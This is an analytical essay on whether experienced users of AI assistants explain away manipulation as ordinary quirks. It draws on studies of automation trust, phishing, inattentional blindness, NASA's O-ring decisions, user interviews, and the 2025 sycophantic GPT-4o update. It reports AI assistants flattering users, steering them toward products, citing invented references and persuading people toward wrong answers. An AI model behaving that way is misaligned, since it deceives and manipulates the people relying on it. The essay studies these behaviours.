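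Users of AI assistants may apply the explanation "AI does odd things" too broadly. They may use it both when a model invents references and when an assistant lists lamps, even though the first behavior doesn't explain the second.

The parallel is imperfect because the experimenters gave the students their explanation, whereas most users pick theirs up from experience or from other people. The explanation was also true, and nobody had designed the aid to mislead. Dzindolet and colleagues showed that an innocent explanation can keep trust higher than it should be, which the first half of the hypothesis requires. But they measured trust and reliance over a short experiment, so they did not show that people use such an explanation to dismiss signs of something worse.

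### When errors reduce trust

Students who received no explanation showed a common reaction to errors. *Human Response to an AI-Based Decision Support System* (2022) describes this reaction as "algorithmic aversion", in which people quickly lose confidence in a system after seeing it err, more than they would in a human adviser who made the same mistake. If this always happened, people who use AI assistants daily would be among the most suspicious of them, since they have seen the most errors.

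People lose more trust after some errors than others. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), 75 people tried to recognise images they had seen earlier, received a recommendation from an automated aid, and then gave a final answer. They rated their trust after each of 40 rounds. Failures changed trust more than successes did. Trust fell more after a failure when the final answer was wrong, and slightly more if the person had been right before seeing the recommendation. *Factors that affect trust and reliance on an automated aid* (2006), a dissertation, found that people trusted the automation less, and thought it less reliable, when its errors were more recent.

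People can also rely on a machine too little. *Leaving money on the table* compared how 127 people used a diagnostic aid in a detection task with the best possible strategy. They fell furthest short of that strategy when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest, because they did not rely on the aid enough. So people do not always become complacent with reliable machines.

An experiment with conversational AI helps explain when errors reduce trust. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, asked people 30 hard questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, each with two possible answers. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. The researchers instructed some assistants to always argue for the right answer, some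 to do so half the time, and some to always argue for the wrong answer.

When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to accept advice from helpful assistants 67% of the time and from unhelpful ones 21%. Without this feedback, the always-wrong assistant persuaded them 48% of the time and the always-right one 38%. Trust in the helpful assistants tended to be high from the start and to fall only when people saw evidence of mistakes.

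The participants had little besides feedback to judge the assistant by. In a trial of the questions, 90 other students got 47% right, slightly worse than guessing. People who knew more physics might have caught the unhelpful assistant without feedback, just as senior radiologists caught more of the wrong suggestions.

Together, these experiments suggest that errors reduce trust when people can recognise them, when they are recent or costly, and when nobody has explained them away. Complacency is more likely when errors are rare, when people are busy, or when checking is hard. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to AI as its output becomes harder to verify.

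Someone who uses an assistant every day may therefore be suspicious of some of its answers and complacent about others. She has looked up references that turned out not to exist, so she distrusts its references. She has never found out whether its shopping advice was any good, so she may trust that as much as she did on her first day. Lee and See call trust that varies between a machine's functions "functional specificity". It is usually a strength, because it lets people use the parts of a machine that work. But she has learned to distrust only the functions whose errors she could see, and an assistant can manipulate her without making visible errors.

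### Errors that favour someone

Autopilots and diagnostic aids fail because a part breaks, a sensor gives a wrong reading or a program handles a case badly. These errors don't normally benefit anyone. Manipulation, by contrast, leads people in a consistent direction, and each step may seem helpful.

Lee and See distinguish three kinds of information on which people can base their trust in a machine: its performance, the process by which it works, and the purpose its designers built it for. Most of the experiments above concern performance, because they test whether people notice that a grade, a warning or an answer is wrong. An assistant that steers its user towards one shop could perform very well by that standard, giving correct facts and recommending products that arrive on time. To notice the steering, the user would need to doubt the assistant's purpose, and a record of accurate answers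 is little evidence of what that purpose is.

She may not discover the mistake from the outcome either. Participants in the study by Jones and colleagues grew wary because someone showed them the right answers. If a person buys an amber lamp and sleeps well, the lamp will seem to have worked, and she will probably never learn that the lights she already owned would have done the same. She may then trust the assistant more after it has manipulated her. In this respect, studies of automation probably understate the problem.

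In another respect, these studies may overstate the problem. Random failures have little in common, so spotting one doesn't help much with the next, whereas a consistent bias gives users a pattern they could learn. The closest case in the experiments is the always-wrong assistant, which people learned to resist only when they received feedback. It is still an imperfect stand-in for a manipulative assistant, because its wrong answers did not all favor the same party and five short conversations left little time to see a pattern.

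Jones and colleagues also found that flattery was the tactic most strongly associated with successful persuasion in their transcripts. They did not vary flattery by itself, so flattery may not have been what changed people's minds. But few regular users of AI assistants would count flattery as a system failure.

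## How experts and novices detect anomalies in other fields

Phishing is probably the closest parallel outside AI to manipulation by an AI assistant. Criminals write phishing emails to deceive people, whereas autopilots and diagnostic aids fail by accident. The sender poses as a bank, an employer or a colleague to get money, a password or a click on a harmful link. The email arrives among many genuine messages, some of which are also a little odd. Someone using an AI assistant would similarly have to distinguish manipulation from harmless quirks.

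### Phishing emails

For *How Experts Detect Phishing Scam Emails* (2020), Wash interviewed 21 IT experts about phishing emails they had caught in their own inboxes. The experts began reading without suspicion, trying to understand the email and how it related to the rest of their lives, and noticed small things that seemed off as they read. *How to Identify Phishing Emails and Foil Attacks* (Route Fifty, 2021), Wash's summary of his research, gives some examples. An executive who is usually too busy to fix typos might send an email without any, or a bank might put account details in the email itself instead of in its secure messaging system.

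These discrepancies made the experts uneasy, but they became suspicious only when something reminded them of phishing, usually a link they were supposed to click. They then looked for technical details that would confirm whether the email was phishing. So even experts tolerate oddities until another explanation occurs to them. But Wash asked only about phishing emails the experts had caught, so the study can't show how often they explain the oddities away and never become suspicious.

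Wash, Nthala and Rader (2021), in *Knowledge and Capabilities that Non-Expert Users Bring to Phishing Detection*, surveyed 297 Americans without technical expertise, each of whom described one suspicious email. Almost all the emails (95%) were unexpected, and 86% of respondents found theirs different from their usual email, although 72% felt they had received others like it. The request to do something stood out to 76% of respondents, links to 44%, and mistakes or poor quality to 41%. Most respondents investigated in some way, and 78% concluded that the email was unsafe. Their technical checks were weaker, as only 12% looked more closely at a link, and over a third of those did so by clicking on it.

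These people seem to have noticed and interpreted the signs quite well, but the survey covered only emails they remembered as suspicious. Someone who found an email odd and thought no more about it would have had nothing to report. Another 315 people who otherwise qualified could not recall a suspicious email.

In *How Non-Experts Try to Detect Phishing Scam Emails*, Nthala and Wash sent a fake message from the IT department to 31 university staff who did not work in IT, to study failures to detect phishing as well as successes. They interviewed the staff a few days later. Sixteen had tried to log in on the fake page. Only six people remembered the login page in the interviews.

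One participant, whom the researchers call Alice, noticed that the email came from an address she had never seen, although she had received many emails from the IT department. But her own department had once asked for a special address, so she supposed that IT had one too. The link also worried her, because a colleague had once clicked on one that infected several computers. Her department's name and the IT department's contact details then reassured her. She had also recently been in trouble with her boss for not acting on an email. She clicked, thought the survey looked like something her organisation would send, and filled it in.

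Alice had noticed the signs and thought of the right explanation. She complied partly because she knew enough about her workplace to explain the signs away. A new employee might not have known about special addresses, but might also not have noticed that this one was unusual.

In *Falling for Phishing* (2021), participants similarly overlooked signs of phishing when an email looked like others they had received. They also distrusted some genuine emails because of an unfamiliar detail, such as a logo.

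Wash interviewed non-experts and writes in Route Fifty that almost everyone noticed several problems in a fake email and felt uncomfortable about it. The hard part was remembering that phishing exists and might explain the problems. The people who were good at this had stories about particular incidents, such as a colleague who had fallen for a phishing email.

This research supports the first half of the hypothesis as a description of how people dismiss warning signs. It does not show that experience makes people dismiss them more often, because none of these studies compares people with much email experience to people with little. Wash's experts knew more about technology than his non-experts, but both groups had presumably been reading email for years.

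The second half of the hypothesis gets partial support for the same reason. Many people felt that something was wrong without thinking of phishing, as the hypothesis predicts novices would, but these people were not novices. They could notice oddities because they knew what their email normally looked like. Someone in his first week with an AI assistant doesn't yet know what its normal behavior looks like. He has probably also heard fewer stories about assistants that steer people than about phishing.

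### Trick playing cards

The feeling that something is off, without knowing what, also appears in a much older experiment. In *On the Perception of Incongruity*, Bruner and Postman (1949) showed 28 students playing cards, including trick cards such as a red six of spades. They showed each card for longer and longer, from 10 milliseconds up to one second, until the student named it correctly twice in a row. Students needed an average of 28 milliseconds for normal cards and 114 for trick cards.

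All but one of the students at some point mistook a trick card for a normal one. They might call a red six of spades the six of hearts. One student called a black three of hearts the three of spades 44 times in a row. Some reported a "sense of wrongness" before they could say what was wrong. Six noticed that the symbols seemed the wrong way up while still naming the wrong suit, and four of these six went on to recognise the card.

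Earlier experience helped only if it included trick cards:

| What the student had already seen | Time needed to recognise a trick card |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 360 milliseconds |
| One or more normal cards | 420 milliseconds |
| One trick card | 230 milliseconds |
| Two or three trick cards | 84 milliseconds |

The rise from 360 to 420 was not statistically significant. Data/frame theory predicts the same pattern for users of AI assistants.

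The students who had seen several trick cards had also had more practice at the task, and the design could not fully separate the effects of exposure and practice. Bruner and Postman argued that practice alone could not explain the improvement, since practice with normal cards did not help. Their claim that people resist seeing what they don't expect is more doubtful. FORRT's *ON THE PERCEPTION OF INCONGRUITY*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one replication, by Horner and Tung in 2011, with mixed results. Horner and Tung concluded that their findings did not fit the idea of resistance. People may just need longer to identify something unfamiliar.

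The students sensed that something was wrong only because they knew playing cards well. Someone who had never seen a pack would have no reason to find a red spade strange, and someone new to AI assistants may likewise have no reason to find manipulative behavior strange.

### Hidden gorillas

In 2013, Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe asked radiologists and untrained people to search CT scans of lungs for nodules, small growths that may be cancerous. They had inserted a picture of a gorilla, about 48 times the size of a typical nodule, into the last scan. Twenty of the 24 radiologists missed it, though eye tracking showed that most of those 20 had looked straight at it. None of the untrained observers saw it.

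The result counts against the idea that novices notice more because they have fewer fixed expectations. The untrained observers had no habit of dismissing odd shapes in scans, but they were busy with a difficult task, and none of them noticed the gorilla. Four radiologists did. With so few participants, this difference is weak evidence that radiologists notice more, but it doesn't suggest that they notice less.

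In another version of the experiment, experts did notice less than novices. Robson and Tangen (2023), in *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, asked 40 fingerprint analysts and 40 novices whether pairs of prints matched. In the last pair, one print contained a gorilla. For half of the participants, the gorilla was small and near the edge. Six of 20 analysts and four of 20 novices noticed it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For the other half, it covered most of the print, and the researchers had blended it in to look like thickened ridges. Only two of 20 analysts noticed this gorilla, compared with nine of 20 novices, although the analysts spent about twice as long looking.

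Fingerprint ridges thicken when a finger presses harder, so analysts learn to ignore thickness. The large gorilla therefore looked to them like a harmless variation they had seen many times. This is quite close to the first half of the hypothesis, which is about quirks. The difference was significant only when the researchers counted people who mentioned the gorilla in answer to follow-up questions, so the result needs to be tested again with more participants.

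The analysts' habit of ignoring thickness probably also made them better at their job. They judged 93% of the pairs correctly, compared with 69% for novices, and never declared a match between prints from different sources. An experienced user who scrolls past product lists may likewise read faster and usually miss nothing important.

Finding one problem can also distract people from the next. According to the review *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, radiologists who notice one abnormality in an image can become less likely to notice others. Similarly, a user who catches an invented reference in an AI's reply might feel she has finished checking the reply, and not ask why it recommends a particular shop.

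### Rare targets

People who know what they are looking for still miss it more often when it is rare. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task like screening baggage at an airport. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did.

The effect also occurs in medicine. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a study by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe in which specialists missed 30% of cancers during ordinary clinical work, where cancer is rare. They missed only 12% of the same cancers in a set of images where it was common. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of a baggage-screening game spotted 92% of illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but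 only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

Searchers seem to decide sooner that there is nothing to find, which mostly changes their criterion. Some of the misses are hasty responses, and people catch many of them if they can correct their last answer. Practice on planted targets with immediate feedback also reduces the effect, but the benefit depends on how often people practise with that kind of target.

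This research suggests that experience could keep users from noticing manipulation even if they never thought of it as a quirk. Unlike a newcomer, someone who has read thousands of harmless replies has learned to expect little manipulation, either because it is rare or because she rarely recognises it, and may stop looking for it.

### Chess players and familiar moves

In a 2008 study by Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet, chess players had to find the quickest way to win from a given position. One winning sequence was well known, and a less familiar one was shorter. Many strong players found the well-known sequence and then missed the shorter one, although they could find it when the researchers changed the position so that the well-known one no longer worked. The familiar solution reduced experts' performance to about that of players three standard deviations below them in skill,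 but the stronger the players were, the less it affected them.

In a related experiment, the researchers tracked players' eye movements. Players who had found the familiar solution said they were searching for a better one, but they kept looking at the squares that mattered for the solution they already had. They seem to have been mistaken about what they were checking, like the pilots who remembered signs of a fire that had never appeared.

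Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, tested what happens when the familiar move is bad. If the move was good but not the best, both experts and novices who chose it kept looking at it throughout. If it was a blunder, all the experts and most of the novices avoided it. The explanation "it's just a quirk" resembles the good move. It is usually correct and seldom leads to obvious harm, so a user has little reason to look for a better one.

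Expertise can also go out of date. *Overcoming the Shadow of Expertise*, a review of research on inflexible experts, describes three experiments with tax practitioners and students. When the researchers introduced new tax rules, the practitioners' old knowledge interfered with their reasoning, while the students learned quickly. Companies change their AI assistants often, so a user may have learned how a version behaves that no longer exists. If the assistant starts recommending products after an update, she might be worse than a new user at noticing any manipulation.

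### Police officers and lies

Experience sometimes makes people more suspicious. In 2002, Christian Meissner and Saul Kassin pooled earlier experiments on lie detection and ran a new one, in which police investigators and students judged whether people in videos were lying or telling the truth. Investigators and people with training in lie detection were no more accurate than untrained people, but they called more of the speakers liars. In signal detection theory, this means experience and training had lowered their criterion for calling someone a liar and left their sensitivity about the same.

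The direction of the change probably depends on what people usually encounter. Investigators deal with suspects they often have reason to doubt, while AI users see mostly harmless replies. Both groups may never find out whether a particular suspect lied or a particular reply was manipulative, so they can settle into a habit of judgement without becoming more accurate.

So the police study limits the first half of the hypothesis without contradicting it. Someone whose experience of AI comes mostly from reading about deceptive systems might become like the investigators and suspect many innocent replies.

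### Normalised deviance at NASA

On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets, and hot gas had escaped. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan asked why NASA had kept flying shuttles although its engineers knew that the O-rings were being damaged. She called the process by which NASA came to accept this damage the normalisation of deviance.

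The joint's designers had not expected hot gas to reach the rings. After the shuttle's second flight, in 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one of them. They ran tests and concluded that the ring could lose much more material and still seal the joint, and that a second ring would hold if the first failed, so they accepted the risk. When erosion returned on later flights, it was within the range they now expected, so it no longer seemed a warning. When the damage became worse, they analysed it again and extended the range.

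Vaughan argued that managers had followed the safety rules, although many people believed they had knowingly broken them to keep to the schedule. She argued that each decision looked reasonable given the ones before it. Every shuttle that landed safely seemed to confirm that the engineers had understood the problem.

The night before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying in the cold. They had seen worse leakage after an earlier cold launch, but they could not prove that cold was the cause. NASA managers challenged the advice, and Morton Thiokol's managers withdrew it. The discussion that night focused on flights with damaged O-rings, which on their own showed no clear relation to temperature. The presidential commission that investigated the accident looked at all the flights and found damage on three of the 20 with joints at 66°F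 or warmer, and on all four at 63°F or colder.

Vaughan's account resembles the first half of the hypothesis, with an organisation in place of a single user. NASA's engineers noticed the damage, measured it and wrote reports about it, but they gradually came to consider it normal. The same might happen to a daily AI user, who could describe all her assistant's oddities without finding any of them worrying. She would also have no test results, reviewers or record of past replies to show her how far her standards had moved.

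### When expertise helps

The cases suggest that expertise helps people detect an anomaly when they get quick feedback and already know that kind of anomaly, but hurts when a harmless explanation is always available.

| Case | Quick feedback? | Known kind of anomaly? | Harmless explanation at hand? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IT experts and phishing | Yes, if they investigate | Yes | Yes | They caught the emails, but the study covered only successes |
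| Trick cards | Partly, once a student sees the trick | Only after the first trick card | Yes, a normal card | Seeing trick cards helped, seeing normal ones did not |
| Gorilla in a lung scan | No | No | No obvious one | No clear difference from novices |
| Gorilla in a fingerprint | No | No | Yes, uneven pressure | Experts noticed the large gorilla less |
| Rare cancers | Seldom | Yes | Yes, most patients are healthy | Specialists missed more when cancer was rare |
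| Chess | For blunders | More so for stronger players | Yes, a familiar winning move | Experts missed the best move, the strongest least often |
| Police and lies | Seldom | Yes | Less so than a guilty one | More suspicion, no more accuracy |
| O-rings at NASA | Yes, but misleading | Only in part | Yes, earlier safe flights | Engineers accepted growing damage |

The fingerprint, card and chess studies fit the rule well, and the lung scans do not contradict it. Phishing fits less clearly, because IT experts know about the anomaly but also have a harmless explanation for it. They accept that explanation until something reminds them of phishing, so knowing about an anomaly helps only if people think of it in time. Alice did think of phishing, but she decided against asking her contact in the IT department and so missed feedback that might have saved her.

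The rule does not explain why specialists missed more than twice as large a share of breast cancers when the disease was rare, since they know what it looks like either way. Rarity therefore has to be part of the rule. The police study also requires a change, because investigators became more suspicious, not less. Without good feedback, experience seems to strengthen whichever explanation people's work has made most familiar, whether or not that explanation is harmless.

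NASA got feedback after every shuttle flight, but a safe landing showed only that the O-rings had held that time, not that the engineers were right about why. Similarly, a user who sleeps well after buying a lamp her assistant recommended still doesn't know whether the assistant had good reasons for recommending it.

With these changes, the rule predicts that daily use will make people more likely to dismiss the lamps. Daily users seldom find out whether a recommendation served someone else's interests, few have knowingly met a manipulative assistant, and they can always tell themselves that AI does odd things. The prediction for novices is less clear. They don't know of any AI quirks that could explain the lamps, but the playing-card and lung-scan studies suggest that many of them would not notice anything odd.

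## What users say and report: interviews and public incidents

Shi and colleagues showed the reply about lamps to 34 regular users of AI assistants, and 31 of them recognised it as manipulative. If regular use taught people to scroll past such lists, more of them should have missed it. But the researchers asked these participants about manipulation and also showed them a second reply that recommended no products. Someone choosing a light colour at bedtime would not have that help.

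Interviews and public complaints let people explain an assistant's odd behaviour in their own words, which experiments with autopilots and X-rays seldom do. But these accounts are weaker evidence of how often people notice manipulation, because people can't report manipulation they missed.

### Eleven pairs of replies

Shi and colleagues listed 11 manipulative tactics from earlier research and 482 reported incidents involving chatbots and language models. They wrote a scenario for each tactic, with one reply that used it and one that did not. In interviews lasting 60 to 90 minutes, participants compared the replies, said whether they saw manipulation, and explained how they would respond.

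The researchers left manipulation out of the study's advertisement to avoid suggesting the idea to people. But the consent form mentioned it, and participants were asked about it after every pair of replies, so they judged most of the replies knowing what the researchers were interested in.

Some tactics were much easier to recognise than others.

| Tactic | What the reply did | Participants who recognised it (of 34) |
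|---|---|---|
| Simulated intimacy | Played a Disney princess and made sexual advances to a 14-year-old | 31 |
| Brand favouritism | Listed lamps in answer to a question about colour | 31 |
| Simulated authority | Claimed to be a licensed counsellor | 29 |
| Padding | Explained a simple programming bug at needless length | 19 |
| Flattery | Put the user's IQ in the top 1–2% after a request for no flattery | 17 |
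| Opaque training data | Summarised an article that readers normally pay for | 15 |

On average, participants recognised about 7.5 of the 11 tactics (68%), and individuals ranged from 2 to all 11. Elsewhere in the paper, the total is 310 recognitions out of a possible 374 (83%), or about nine per person. The counts for single tactics differ too. In the second set of figures, 25 people recognised the flattery and 19 the opaque training data. Shi and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy. Both sets rank the lamps above flattery and flattery above opaque training data, so this ranking is safer than any of the percentages.

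Even the ranking may not hold outside these scenarios. Each tactic appeared in only one scenario, so flattery may be hard to recognise in general, or this example may have been mild. A chatbot that makes sexual advances to a child would shock even someone who had never used a chatbot. The rates also count only how often people recognised manipulation that was present, so we can't tell whether they were good at detecting it or just quick to suspect it.

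### Why participants missed the manipulation

Participants often missed manipulative tactics because the reply resembled what they expected from a chatbot. In one scenario, a user has decided to stop taking medication and the assistant praises the decision. Several participants saw the praise as ordinary kindness. One found it heart-warming until she read a more cautious reply, then felt deceived. Others mistook padding for thoroughness, or concentrated so hard on the task that they hardly noticed how the assistant answered.

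A few people noticed something strange but doubted their own judgement or trusted the system too much to question it. Shi and colleagues give "that's probably just how the LLM works" as an example. An experienced user could say this because she has seen the behaviour many times, and a newcomer because he doesn't know what else it might mean. The remark fits both halves of the hypothesis, so it doesn't strongly support either.

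Past experience with AI could both help and hinder the same person. One participant immediately recognised invented references because ChatGPT had often given her links that did not match the articles it described. But she noticed nothing wrong with the flattery about IQ, and said afterwards that it would have "subtly influenced" her if nobody had pointed it out. She had been able to check the links by opening them but had no similar way to check compliments, so she may have learned from those only that assistants are polite.

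Another participant had once asked an assistant for product advice and received what she called "random Amazon links", so she was immediately suspicious of the lamps. But she thought it made sense to recommend products from Amazon, since so many people shop there, and the links didn't bother her. She recognized the sales pitch but saw little reason to resist it.

In 57 of the 310 cases (18%) where participants recognised a tactic, they preferred the manipulative reply anyway. Only one of 31 people preferred the reply with the lamps, while eight of 25 preferred the one with the flattery. One man said everyone expects advertising to be part of the business model. His expectation was probably accurate, but it made him more willing to put up with the ads. Others wanted to resist but didn't think they could. One planned to tell the assistant that he had no interest in buying anything, while another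 saw no option but to stop using it.

The interviews support the first half of the hypothesis as a description of how regular users explain manipulation away. They cannot show that regular use causes this, because the study had no novices for comparison. The 34 participants were aged 18 to 29 and had all used a language model at least five times in the past month, and 30 of them used one at least several times a week. Shi and colleagues excluded people with very little experience, reasoning that they often lack stable expectations and would find it hard to judge whether a reply was unusual. That reasoning is close to the second half of the hypothesis, but the researchers assumed it and did not test it.

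The researchers also checked whether participants who rated their understanding of AI more highly recognised more tactics, and found no clear trend. This is weak evidence about whether knowledge helps, because there were only 34 participants and self-ratings are a poor measure of what people know, as Verí's comparison of ratings and test scores showed.

### Unease without an explanation

In Shi and colleagues' interviews, some regular users showed the unease that the hypothesis predicts for novices. A man who rated his understanding of AI at 3 out of 5 said that a chatbot's sudden personal question "crossed a line" and made him uncomfortable, but he did not call it manipulative, and at another point he described it as a fun twist. A woman who also rated herself at 3 could not decide who was to blame for one reply and said, "it just feels wrong."

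Participants with the lowest self-ratings fit the prediction less well. A woman who rated herself at 1 said she would assume the AI was right that she was in the top 1–2% for intelligence. Another participant, who gave a self-rating of 2, took a possibly biased suggestion as objective fact. Neither reported unease. These are only two people, but their answers suggest that someone who knows little about AI may defer to it without first finding anything odd.

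Participants also disagreed about what had caused the manipulation. For the fake counsellor, 22 blamed the company, eight blamed the model and two blamed the user. For a reply with invented references, 13 blamed the model and 11 the company. Invented references are a well-known flaw of language models, so people may have found it easier to see them as a malfunction. Shi and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that people who think of an assistant as merely predicting text may resist its influence but overlook subtle cues.

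Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems*, asked people about deceptive answers from ChatGPT. They counted any false, inaccurate or misleading answer as deceptive, whether or not it was intended to deceive, so most of their examples are errors. Of 220 people surveyed in Britain and the United States, 118 had received oversimplified answers, 104 had received outdated ones, and 59 had encountered misleading implications. The researchers recruited only people who had already noticed deceptive answers, so the survey cannot show how many users miss them.

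After receiving such answers, 54% of respondents kept using ChatGPT as before, 39% used it less and 7% stopped. People who claimed extensive or expert knowledge of language models were more likely to carry on. Zhan and colleagues report this difference as significant, but its p-value of 0.006 is just above the 0.005 threshold they set to allow for multiple tests. Even if the difference is real, carrying on may be sensible for someone who knows which answers to check.

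The researchers then interviewed 12 of the respondents in early 2024. Six suggested reasons for the wrong answers, and the other six found the answers strange but could not explain them.

| Self-rated knowledge of ChatGPT | Interviewees | Offered an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Extensive | 3 | 2 |
| Moderate | 6 | 4 |
| Limited | 3 | 0 |

This is quite close to the second half of the hypothesis, although the numbers are tiny. The categories are also doubtful, because the interviewees described how ChatGPT works in much the same way whatever their rating.

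In the interviews, a robotics engineer with extensive knowledge said that ChatGPT had not lied to him and that he took its false answers as "incompetence". He was probably right about the errors he had seen. A solicitor checked almost every answer in detail but admitted that he would accept an answer as true if he didn't know the subject. Someone with his habits might look very careful in a survey and still be easy to steer on an unfamiliar subject.

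### Users who test their assistants

*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) analyses how people on a ChatGPT forum on Reddit recognised and responded to sycophancy. It draws on 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments written between July and December 2025.

Some users had run simple experiments. One proposed bad business ideas to see whether ChatGPT would object, and it supported them all. Others sent the same question to several assistants, or asked it twice in different words. One user asked ChatGPT a worried question about whether bananas had made him ill, and also asked neutrally for their benefits and drawbacks. Comparing the answers, he concluded that ChatGPT had followed his lead the first time. Recognising hidden influence requires comparing many conversations, which tests like these partly do.

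These tests work best when the user already knows the right answer, as with a deliberately bad business plan. To test the advice to buy lamps, a user could ask several assistants about light and sleep. If only one recommended products, she would have reason to ask why. If all of them did, she still couldn't tell whether their answers came from the same web pages or reflected similar commercial aims.

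Comparisons from memory are less reliable. One user wrote that the April version of GPT-4o was objective and that versions after May had become too agreeable. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's account that it released its most flattering version in late April and withdrew it within days.

Users also explained sycophancy in very different ways. Some thought it was a by-product of training on human ratings, and many thought it was a deliberate choice to keep people talking. One pointed to a hidden instruction for GPT-4o to match the user's tone. Others blamed people for wanting praise. So users who notice the same behaviour may still disagree about what it means, even after discussing it for months.

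One comment matches the first half of the hypothesis almost exactly. The commenter advised others to ignore compliments, and said that after a while his eyes had begun to skip past them to the content. He knew the praise was there and what it was, but had stopped reading it. This probably does him no harm as long as the part he skips contains only praise.

People who post about sycophancy on Reddit are not typical users, and the researchers found the posts by searching for words related to it. The posts show that experienced users can notice flattery and devise tests for it, but not how many do.

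### The GPT-4o update

Some expert testers were the first to sense a problem with the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025. These testers spend considerable time talking to each new model before its release, and they felt that this one was slightly off. OpenAI reports that some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. The company had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but its release process had no test for it.

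In this case, some of the most experienced people noticed something odd but didn't identify what it was, which is what the hypothesis predicts for novices. Their experience seems to have given them a sense of how the model normally behaved, which helped them notice that it had changed. But their impression was vague, and good-looking numbers counted against it.

Those numbers came partly from a trial of the new version with a small group of users. OpenAI looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which replies they preferred and how much they used the model. All of these measure whether people like an assistant, so a model that flattered people successfully would tend to do well. The ratings can't show whether the trial users missed the flattery or noticed it and enjoyed it.

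OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, after monitoring user feedback and internal signals, it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's hidden instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025) that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback.

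Some users described the behaviour much more bluntly than the testers had. One wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, that the model called people brilliant and even divine, and that this was manipulation. But the user was responding to OpenAI's own explanation, and by then anyone following the news knew what to call the problem.

OpenAI could have reversed the update this quickly even if most users had not seen through the flattery. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. If the update had reached all of them and only one in 100,000 had complained, OpenAI would have received 5,000 complaints. The company has not said how many people complained or how long they had been using ChatGPT.

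The flattery was also extreme and appeared over a couple of days. OpenAI had expected the update to be fairly subtle and did not announce it prominently, but regular users could compare the model with the one they had used earlier that week. Someone who first opened ChatGPT that Saturday had no earlier version to compare it with and might have assumed that all assistants talked like that. If the same change had happened gradually over a year, regular users might have become used to it, as NASA's engineers became used to damaged O-rings.

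### Real faults among routine complaints

A second incident shows how a company can overlook what experienced users have noticed. In March 2026, people began to complain that Claude Code, a programming tool made by the AI company Anthropic, was getting worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traced the complaints to three changes:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning the model did before answering, to make it faster.
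- On 26 March, it introduced a bug that made the model keep losing its earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for an hour, so that it seemed forgetful and repetitive.
- On 16 April, it added a hidden instruction to keep replies short, which made the code worse.

Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first it could not easily distinguish the reports from normal variation in user feedback. Its staff and tests did not reproduce the problems. The bug got past several human and automated code reviews, and Anthropic needed more than a week to find its cause. The hidden instruction had passed weeks of internal testing, and only a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop in performance on one test.

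The company had reversed all three changes by 20 April. It credited users who had sent feedback through the tool or posted specific examples its engineers could reproduce.

Fortune (2026) reported that some of the tool's most committed users had complained and cancelled their subscriptions, and that a senior AI executive at the chip maker AMD had called it unusable for complex engineering. Several users felt that the company had "gaslit" them by acting as if nothing was wrong. These heavy users did not dismiss the tool's failures as ordinary AI mistakes, which counts against the first half of the hypothesis.

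Unlike the user with the lamps, however, the programmers could find out quite soon whether the code worked, and they knew how well the tool had done similar jobs before. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the changes steered anyone.

The incident also shows why a collection of complaints can be hard to interpret. The three changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad and inconsistent decline. A user could have mistakenly dismissed each bad answer as a quirk or attributed them all to a single cause.

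Complaints about an assistant that kept recommending one shop would probably be even easier to overlook. Many people complain about unwanted product lists, and a company would need to notice that these particular complaints involved the same shop. A reproducible example would help less than it did with Claude Code, because any of the innocent explanations could account for a single list of lamps.

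### Users as auditors

Users have sometimes solved this problem by investigating together. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) examines cases in which ordinary people uncovered harmful behaviour in systems they used. In one, a researcher posted a picture of himself and a Black colleague on Twitter, and the site's software cropped the colleague out of the preview. Other users posted their own pictures and argued over what the results meant. Twitter said it had tested the software for bias before using it.

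In another case, users of the travel site Booking.com noticed that hotel ratings did not match what they expected, and began to examine how the site calculated them. Small businesses also jointly investigated whether the review site Yelp was biased against companies that did not buy advertising. The Yelp case is quite similar to the lamps, since the businesses suspected that a system presented as neutral favoured whoever paid.

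Shen and colleagues argue that users can find such problems whether or not they understand the algorithm, often because they know something about the subject or setting that developers do not. One team spent months looking for bias in image-captioning software, but learned only after its release that it labelled mosques and synagogues as churches. A person who attends a mosque can see that mistake without any experience of captioning software. *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023) reports that people's own experience of bias guides how they look for it. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) cites behavioural studies of why users, alone and in groups, find harms that expert-led audits miss.

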